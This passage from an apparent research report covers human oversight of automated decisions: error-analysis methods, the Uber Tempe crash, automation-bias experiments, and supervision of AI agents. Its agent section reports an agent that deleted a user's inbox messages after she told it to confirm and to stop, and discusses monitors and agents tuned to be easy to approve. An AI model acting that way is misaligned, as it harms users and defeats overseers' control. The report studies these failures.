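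For each instruction, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it when it is needed, as when the caseworker fails to override a wrong refusal.
- The controller gives it when it does harm, as when she overrides a correct payment.
- It comes at the wrong time, such as after the claimant's rent was due.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long, as when the manager suspends the software during a fault and restarts it before anyone has fixed the problem.

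Finally, they look for the reasons a controller might do this, including a wrong picture of the system. In the payslip example, they would ask why the caseworker misread the tick, and might find that an update had changed its meaning. The remedy could be as simple as a label reading "received, not checked". HEART has a condition for a mismatch between the operator's and the designer's picture of the world, with a multiplier of up to 8, but the office could not work out from that number which label to change.

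The same analysis applies to the manager. If she sees that caseworkers seldom override the software, she may conclude that it is accurate and give them more claims. They then have less time to find errors and override it even less often, which seems to confirm her view. An analysis that covered only the caseworker's screen would miss this.

STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the green tick or the manager's mistake causes more wrong refusals. It can also produce more scenarios than an office has time to handle. The office could rank them by how severe the harm would be, as the FDA does with tasks.

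### Threats to the overseer

All these methods mainly consider people who mean well. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, note that oversight also gives attackers a new target, because someone who controls the overseer can get past the safeguard. They adapt threat modelling, which security specialists use to examine a computer system from an attacker's point of view.

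The analysis has four steps. Analysts first map how information passes between the system, its users, the overseers and their managers, and list what needs protecting. They then identify threats to each item, choose countermeasures, and check that they have left out nothing important. The items to protect include the overseers' login details and any personal data they hold. Ditz and colleagues also include the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Two of these conditions concern a caseworker's intentions, which a bribe would undermine, and her self-control, which a threat would take away.

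The results depend on the system, and Ditz and colleagues present their list of threats and countermeasures as a starting point. Their map includes a channel through which users can report problems to overseers. This channel would not cover a claimant who never uses the welfare software, so the office would have to add one for claimants and protect it too.

### Errors by people who never use the system

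Claimants and bystanders also make mistakes, and designers can plan for those in the same way. But IEC 62366-1 defines users as the people who operate or handle a device, so an office that copied its method without changing this definition would study the caseworkers and leave out the claimants.

Suppose the claim form asks for weekly wages, and 300 of the 10,000 claimants each month enter their monthly wages instead. Their incomes look more than four times as high as they are, so the software refuses many of their claims, even though it applies the rule correctly. A caseworker who compares the refusal with the form will find the two consistent, and so will a second caseworker. This is close to what THERP calls complete dependence, because both caseworkers rely on the same mistaken figure. Only someone who looked at the payslips or phoned the claimant would find the error.

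Most people rarely fill in such a form, and they may do so just after losing a job. HEART's largest multiplier, 17, is for an unfamiliar situation that is important but seldom occurs. HEART's task types describe work, so analysts should not use them to calculate a claimant's error rate, but the high multiplier is a good reason to test the form on claimants. The women who answered VioGén's questionnaire in shock after an attack were in a similar position. Designers could test the form with people who are tired, worried or reading in a second language, and have the software flag any wage that looks like a monthly figure.

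The design depends little on whether the person who made the mistake was at fault. The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, was crossing the road illegally, as people often do.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph on a test route. A 49-year-old woman started to walk across the road with her bicycle, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, later reconstructed what happened. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

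| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
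| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for a second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for jaywalking.

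Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to jaywalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. The company had allowed for pedestrians' mistakes in its training but not in its software, so it relied on the operator to compensate for what the software lacked.

Uber relied on the operator for emergency braking too. Its engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms, and the car gave no warning during that second. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. Uber also had Volvo's own emergency braking switch off during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's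 movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator, who was alone in the car, had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. The phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She had completed a three-week course and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so lack of training does not explain her inattention.

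Uber could have used its camera footage to estimate how often its test-car operators looked away from the road. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, however, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked those of the operator in the fatal 2018 crash. The company knew that the error occurred, because it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule from April 2017 to February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. In STPA's terms, its managers had a wrong picture of what the operators were doing and too little feedback to correct it.

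Until autumn 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a simpler tablet for taking notes and removed the second person so that it could test more cars. If a second person had looked away from the road as often as this operator did, both would have been looking away at once 12% of the time assuming independence, or 23% assuming THERP's high dependence. Someone with a laptop might have looked down more, but the NTSB noted that a second person also reminds the driver of the job.

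The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. That finding alone could put her in a moral crumple zone, but the NTSB also listed contributing causes: Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests. The pedestrian had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgment. But the road's layout may also have encouraged people to cross there, because a brick feature in the central strip looked like a path, despite signs against crossing. The city later replaced the feature with rocks.

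Uber changed the software to predict jaywalking, keep a person's earlier positions when their classification changed, and brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash. Uber also put a second person back in the car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Each of these changes deals with an error that someone could have listed before the tests began.

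### Do these probabilities fit AI review?

THERP comes from nuclear plants, where trained crews follow written procedures, so its estimates may not hold in other settings. This concern applies only partly to HEART, which Bell and Williams call "not a nuclear specific method" and which analysts have also used in healthcare, rail and aviation.

A more serious problem is that none of HEART's 38 original conditions or two later additions describes a machine that has already suggested a wrong answer. An analyst could try to add such a condition. In the British eye-tracking experiment on breast screening, the median reader's miss rate for cancers that the AI had not flagged was about twice as high with the AI as without it, which suggests a multiplier of about 2. For the caseworker, this would raise the estimated miss rate from 41% to about 81%. But if the analyst had classed the check as a complex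 task, the estimate would rise from 72% to 144%, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. The experiment is also too small to supply a general multiplier.

Multiplying separate factors may be the wrong approach. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) criticises established methods for giving a single operator a single error probability and for treating workload and time pressure as fixed multipliers, even though these conditions interact and change during an event. For example, a caseworker in a hurry may rely more on the system's recommendation, so time pressure would worsen automation bias rather than act separately from it.

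In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether analysts can still use traditional methods for the human part of a human-AI team or should treat the team as one system. He notes that an AI system that is right 94% of the time may be good enough for some purposes, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

A nuclear plant needs estimates because it can't wait for enough serious accidents to measure how often its operators fail. The welfare office can measure how often its caseworkers miss errors, because its software makes 500 errors a month and the office can collect examples from old claims before launch. If caseworkers reviewed 200 known errors and missed 40%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. With errors in one claim in 20, the natural rate, they would have to review 4,000 claims, which would take about 64 hours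 at their usual speed. The office needs HEART's estimate only until it has run this test.

Researchers have begun to replace some of the old assumptions with data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that THERP's levels of dependence never had a documented basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park express dependence as a percentage, from 0% for independent actions to 100% for complete dependence, with THERP's high level at 50%. They estimate it as

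100 × (m − wk) / [w × (1 − k)]

where w is the number of times the first action failed, m is the number of times both failed, and k is the second action's normal failure rate.

Yang and Park applied this to students starting up a simulated reactor, because professional operators made too few errors on the simplified simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. This range suggests that a single level won't suit every pair, but each estimate rests on only 12 to 16 trials. One of the 100% results comes from a single trial in which a student failed at both actions. Yang and Park also took k from another method instead of measuring it, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

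Their formula may be more useful to the welfare office than their results, because the office can use it to measure dependence among its own staff instead of relying on a figure from a reactor. Suppose two caseworkers check the same 500 known errors. Each misses 200, including 140 that both miss. Then w is 200, m is 140 and k is 0.4, which gives a dependence of 50%.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* uses data from 60 participants to estimate how likely people are to report an unannounced fall in an automated system's reliability, depending on the size of the fall and how many trials they have seen. This task is closer to AI review than a reactor start-up is, but noticing a trend is different from catching a particular error. A caseworker who catches 60% of errors would normally find about three in every 100 claims. If the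 software's error rate doubled, she would find about six, and might put the difference down to chance.

Designers can draw some conclusions from even rough estimates. Leaving aside the task type that assumes accurate automation, HEART's estimates of the caseworker's miss rate ranged from 9% to 72%. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, review would reduce total errors only if the caseworker overrode fewer than 4.8% of correct recommendations at the lower miss rate, or fewer than 1.5% at the higher one. The office can therefore conclude before launch that caseworkers must rarely override correct recommendations if review is to reduce total errors, even if it has little idea how many errors they will miss.

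## Which working arrangements help reviewers catch errors?

The office needs arrangements that help caseworkers tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or give them more time for claims where errors are common. Just telling them to be more suspicious would mostly add needless overrides.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In one popular arrangement, the reviewer records a judgment before the software shows its own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick acceptance so that a person has to think when deciding. For example, a caseworker who reads the payslips and writes "pay" before seeing the software's recommendation to refuse has not anchored on it, and will at least notice the disagreement.

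In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found early support for the idea. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

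| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the catch rate, though people without any AI still did far better on meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so the designs probably also led people to reject more good suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two.

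Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately if they reach a verdict before seeing an AI's advice. Participants read witness statements that pointed to a defendant's guilt or innocence, and a fictitious AI sometimes suggested the opposite. In the first experiment, with 150 people, 66% of those who judged first reached the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong advice. But when the first group then saw the advice and had to confirm or change their verdict, their accuracy dropped to 43%, not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. In a second experiment, with 260 people, the two groups' results were almost identical. Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright, but in the first experiment 67 of the 150 settled on a "medium" probability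 of guilt, which was also wrong.

In the newest test, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and recorded a classification first, and could revise it after seeing the AI's answer.

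The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI while it was reliable. Later they did better than the AI, but worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing the AI's answers. That group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder sounds alone do not explain the physicians' decline. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

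In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equaled the catch rate. It was 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The change in results across the blocks differed significantly between the groups. For the last block alone, the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for the gap. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but strong evidence against a large benefit in that block. The researchers had also deliberately paired each sound in the block with the picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, and it is unclear how much of the result came from that mismatch.

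Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Physicians in the judge-first group became less confident even before they saw the AI's answer, although their accuracy had held up. Someone who repeatedly disagrees with a supposedly 96% accurate system may reasonably conclude that the mistake is their own.

Judging first did not clearly help with a more capable AI either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians averaged 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they judged first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but consulting the AI first led to better final diagnoses and next steps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study of 373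 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias.

Judging first also takes time. It added 92 seconds to a case that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes among the physicians who followed Everett and colleagues' instructions. It would add far more time in the welfare office, because caseworkers would have to assess all 10,000 claims properly instead of skimming them.

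A reviewer's recorded first judgment may be more useful than the act of recording it. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party settle disagreements between the person and the AI. In their first experiment, people's first judgments were right 66% of the time, but this fell to 43% when they were allowed to reconsider. Using a third party would have preserved the first judgments. However, the AI must not have access to the reviewer's judgment before it gives its own. Everett and colleagues saw signs in their transcripts that the AI's supposedly independent analysis leaned towards what the physician had just typed.

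### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can expose an error if checking it is easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. In the welfare office, a caseworker can check "refused because the March payslip shows €700 a week" by looking at one document, but would have to review the whole claim to check a list of twelve weighted factors.

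An explanation that is easy to read but hard to check can make reviewers less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited, easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. A likely reason, according to Buçinca and colleagues, is that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine what it says. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

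Newer results are mixed. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which 48 participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 57% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so even a large drop would not have shown that people were catching errors.

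The format of the explanation may matter more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, found mixed results for methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a diagnosis. Results were more consistently good when clinicians had to compare something, such as similar past cases or the evidence for and against a diagnosis. But the two experiments most relevant to automation bias had only 10 and 16 participants. A larger one, with 118, found gains in trust and satisfaction, which people can also feel when the AI is wrong.

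Confidence scores seem no better at helping a reviewer judge a single case. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants when the AI was unsure, but these participants did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Reviewers may also check less carefully when confidence is high, as the earlier fact-checking experiment found. An office could instead use the scores to decide which claims a caseworker sees.

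### Sending only some cases to a person

Under selective referral, the software decides routine cases and passes uncertain or high-stakes ones to a reviewer. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an operator when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Designers have to build in this handover, because software can otherwise continue processing a case even when its measured uncertainty is high.

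The welfare office could then replace 10,000 hurried checks with ten-minute checks of the 960 claims about which the software is least certain. Assume that these claims contain 300 of the software's 500 errors, and that a caseworker with ten minutes per claim catches 90% of the wrong recommendations and overrides 2% of the right ones.

| How the caseworker spends 160 hours | Errors left |
|---|---|
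| Skims all 10,000 claims | 580 |
| Checks 960 randomly chosen claims properly | 475 |
| Checks the 960 least certain claims properly | 243 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the right claims for review. Nearly a third of the referred recommendations are wrong, so errors are no longer rare and needless overrides matter less. If the confidence scores were useless, using them to choose claims would work no better than checking claims at random.

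No one reviews the other 200 errors, because they are in the decisions where the software's confidence was highest. They would probably include refusals of claimants who entered monthly wages as weekly ones, since those refusals look obvious. If the software performs badly for a small group but still reports high confidence, caseworkers may never see any of that group's cases. Referral by stakes has a similar gap, because an office that refers only proposed refusals never checks wrong payments. Some of the claimants who receive them will later face a demand to repay the money.

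Random checks on unreferred claims can reveal such errors, but slowly. If the office set aside 100 of its monthly checks for this, it would find about two errors in a typical month and none in about one month in nine. The claimants affected would already have received their decisions. The EDPS recommends that such samples represent different groups and that the results feed back into the system and the training. Someone over the loop therefore has to monitor the totals while caseworkers handle the referred claims, a division of work Gaube and colleagues also describe. The office would also have to treat the unreferred decisions as fully automated in law.

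### Double review

A second reviewer can work in sequence, knowing the first reviewer's decision, or in parallel, without knowing it. The EDPS considers sequential review suitable when there is time to deliberate, and parallel review better at preventing the first judgment from influencing the second. Even parallel reviewers may make the same mistakes if they work from the same screen and have had the same training.

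Some organisations require a second check only when a reviewer disagrees with the software. In Catalonia's prisons, software called RisCanvi estimates the risk that inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that when an official changes its rating, a different person has to validate the change. Officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, perhaps partly because disagreeing creates extra work.

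The same rule could still help the welfare office a lot. At the original rates, a caseworker who skims every claim makes 680 overrides a month, of which 380 are wrong. A second caseworker could check those 680 properly in about 113 hours. At the 90% and 2% rates assumed above, the second caseworker would uphold 270 of the 300 good overrides and about eight of the bad ones. Total errors would fall from 580 a month to about 238.

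Having a second caseworker review the overrides requires a second salary, and some claimants would wait longer. It also wouldn't catch the 200 wrong recommendations that the first caseworker confirmed. The calculation holds only if the first caseworker keeps overriding the software as before. To keep that behavior from changing, the office could also send the second caseworker a random sample of confirmations, so that agreeing with the software isn't a sure way to avoid scrutiny.

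### Training on real failures

Reviewers can learn what the software's mistakes look like from examples of its failures, whereas a general warning only makes them aware that it makes mistakes. The EDPS recommends including such examples in training and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. In the welfare office, caseworkers could practise on old claims in which an employer had reported the same wages twice. The office should mix these with claims that look odd but are correct, and tell caseworkers afterwards which were which, because practice on failures alone might teach them only to distrust the software.

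General training in AI is not enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which flawed advice lowered scores by 14 percentage points among physicians with 20 hours of AI training. The trial did not test training on AI failures, which might still work.

Experience on the job may not teach reviewers to catch errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with deliberately wrong advice, along with a structured search for contradictions between the advice and the patient's condition. The proposal is sensible but still needs testing. Such training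 also goes out of date, because software updates can remove familiar errors and introduce new ones.

### Seeded threats in airport screening

Airport screeners search for weapons and bombs that very few bags contain. Threat image projection inserts realistic but fictional threats into their X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners have to respond as if the threat were real, and they immediately learn whether they caught it. This makes targets less rare, which should counter the tendency to stop looking too soon, and it gives screeners feedback that real luggage seldom provides.

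The EDPS credits the method with keeping screeners vigilant but gives no detection rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear. It probably depends heavily on how rare real errors are. Adding 100 seeded errors to 10,000 claims would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to about 6%, which caseworkers would hardly notice. If the software made only ten errors a month, the same 100 would raise the share from 0.1% to 1.1%, and caseworkers would see errors eleven times as often.

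Seeding may make people quicker to report errors, which would increase false alarms as well as correct detections. At an airport, a false alarm usually leads to a bag search and a few minutes' delay, but in the welfare office it could lead to the refusal of a valid claim. Seeding therefore makes most sense where an override gets a second check before it takes effect. The office also has to remove every seeded claim before it triggers a letter or a payment.

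### Time, rotation and permission to disagree

The EDPS, drawing on aviation research, says that time pressure can worsen automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) calls the findings on time limits ambiguous. The disagreement matters little to the welfare office, where caseworkers don't have time to read the documents at all. The time a reviewer needs also depends on the question. The EDPS points out that it takes much less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence.

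The main evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks comes from the vigilance research. Caseworkers could alternate between reviewing recommendations, phoning claimants and deciding some claims without the software. This would also keep them in practice at deciding claims themselves, though the office would have to train everyone for several tasks. Rotation alone won't make a harmful job bearable. The EDPS describes social media moderators who must judge violent or abusive material within seconds, often with no psychological support.

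Reviewers also need to be able to override decisions without fearing for their position. An office can judge an override by whether it was reasonable given the file, not by how the case turned out, and can require the same amount of paperwork for confirming and overriding. The evidence that motivation matters is indirect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, all with experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the result. The survey attributes much of the difference to incentives, but experts also know more, and comparing separate studies cannot show which mattered.

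For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops to ask 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience what they wanted as overseers. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said, "You still had to read everything."

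The participants then designed screens on paper. They asked for a clear description of their role, information about where the AI was strong or weak, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with colleagues. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, and one of those two also separated finding errors from fixing them. One participant looked for students the AI might wrongly fail, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group did.

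That last approach seems the most promising because it directs attention to the people an error would hurt most. Other requests could backfire. Some participants wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, and one group gave it the form of a dancing penguin, but Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI may increase bias. Removing the button might suit someone who monitors overall results, but a caseworker who decides each claim needs it.

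Faas and colleagues did not measure whether any of these designs helped reviewers catch more errors, and people's preferences can be a poor guide to that. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that best kept them from following wrong advice.

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is that each arrangement helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, so an arrangement with a weak rating may still be worth trying if it takes little time or money.

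| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Anchoring on the recommendation | Moderate in quantity, but conflicting; no reliable gain in final accuracy | A full assessment of every case |
| Explanations | Not knowing what to check | Mixed; best when checking is quicker than doing the task | Design work, and false reassurance when the advice is wrong |
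| Selective referral | Too little time, and errors too rare to notice | Strong in arithmetic, but dependent on good confidence scores | Confident errors go out unseen unless someone samples them |
| Double review | One person's mistakes and needless overrides | Plausible; depends on how independent the reviewers are | A second salary and some delay |
| Training on real failures | Not recognising typical errors | Limited but encouraging | Staff time, and new examples after each update |
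| Seeded threats | Fading attention when errors are rare | Established practice in airports; size of benefit unclear | Extra cases, more false alarms and careful removal |
| More time per case | Documents left unread | Mixed on bias, but decisive where a proper check is otherwise impossible | More staff or fewer cases |
| Rotation | Fading attention and loss of skill | Indirect, from vigilance research | Training for several tasks |
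| Overriding without penalty | Errors noticed but confirmed anyway | Indirect, from case studies and comparisons between experiments | Possibly more needless overrides |

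## Can people oversee AI agents that act in many steps?

Most of these arrangements are designed for software that makes one recommendation and stops. An AI agent could process the whole claim by reading the documents, looking up the claimant's wages, writing to the employer, calculating the benefit and sending the decision letter. The caseworker would have to oversee a long series of actions, some of which take effect before the claim is finished.

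### What changes when software acts

Suppose the agent takes 50 steps per claim and the caseworker has to approve each one. With 10,000 claims a month, the caseworker has 500,000 steps to check and just over a second for each. If the agent makes 500 wrong steps a month, one check in 1,000 involves an error, compared with one in 20 for the old software. By the break-even formula, a caseworker who catches 60% of the errors can wrongly reject only about 0.06% of the correct steps before the wrong rejections outnumber the errors caught.

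Some errors don't show in any single step. The agent might read a claimant's wages from a payslip, read the same wages from the employer's report, and add the two figures. Both documents are genuine and the addition is correct, but the agent has counted the wages twice. To notice this, the caseworker has to compare steps that may be dozens of approvals apart. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake can also spread through a workflow, because agents move fast and can act across many systems at once.

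The agent may also do something that nobody can undo. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only a sentence the agent had read, and nothing in the software enforced it.

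### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed figures come from the AI company Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for programmers. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

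Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may be because people who approve quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth request.

An automated check, in which a separate classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the check would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, but the results don't include how often the check blocks harmless commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk.

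An earlier report, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers how supervision changes with experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed strategy, approving less and watching for trouble. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt to correct the agent. Anthropic's own model classified 500,000 interruptions, attributing 32% to missing context or corrections and 17% to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users are also those who kept using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

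In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

None of these figures measures whether people notice an agent's ordinary mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

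Programming skill helped, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57% of the defects and the six beginners 17%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

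### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build and use agents makes such failures likely. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions beforehand, and people who check only the finished output miss errors, so somebody has to supervise the agent while it works. That person is usually the user, who must approve steps, judge their accuracy and foresee side effects while trying to finish a task. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, and its interface presents that text in a form that suits the agent's processing better than the overseer's needs.

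Mitchell and colleagues then argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseers lose skill as they use agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficulties.

The evidence for the first part is good, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, but tiredness, unlike lost skill, passes with rest. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from older automation, research into essay writing and other uses of language models, and agent users' self-reports. The programming experiment shows that losing skill would be harmful, but not that agents cause the loss. Nobody appears to have measured the feedback loop.

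Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The programmers' results support this reply, because those who often used agents were no better at finding defects.

Their remedies fall into six groups, and much of the evidence comes from settings without agents:

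| Measures | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records a view before seeing the agent's | Mostly single recommendations and AI-assisted search |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together | Partly research on people who use agents |
| Monitoring of overseers | The employer checks whether review times fall while approvals stay high | Single recommendations and medical alerts; two measures are new proposals |
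| Training | Users regularly do the task without AI | Research on skill loss, mostly without agents |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Mostly research on vigilance and fatigue |
| Role design | The person who approves an action does not benefit from it | Conceptual work on what overseers need |

Friction is the hardest safeguard to carry over to agents that act in many steps. A caseworker can write "pay" before seeing a recommendation, but a 50-step task has no single answer to write down. The user could instead record beforehand what the finished work should look like, including one or two awkward cases, and then compare the agent's work with that description.

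The programming experiment partly tests whether monitoring can detect poor oversight. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. An employer might therefore treat short review times as a sign of poor oversight, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

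### What a fallible person can check

An organisation can ask people to approve each action, approve a plan, set limits in advance or review the log afterwards. Each gives the person something different to judge:

| Arrangement | What a person can reasonably check | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether an action is plainly dangerous or has nothing to do with the task | The combined effect of many actions, and single errors once attention fades |
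| Approving a plan | Whether the goal and the main steps make sense | Departures from the plan and mistakes in carrying it out |
| Setting limits | Whether the agent should ever spend, send, delete or read certain things | Unwanted actions within the limits |
| Reviewing the log | Whether the result fits the request, and what happened at a suspicious step | Small errors in a long record; the review also comes too late to prevent harm |

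Yan compared several forms of oversight in an experiment where 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 60% of the seven and about 6% of the actions the task required. A second group saw only the actions that an automated review referred to them, which included all seven, and blocked 54% of the seven. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information, and blocked 40%.

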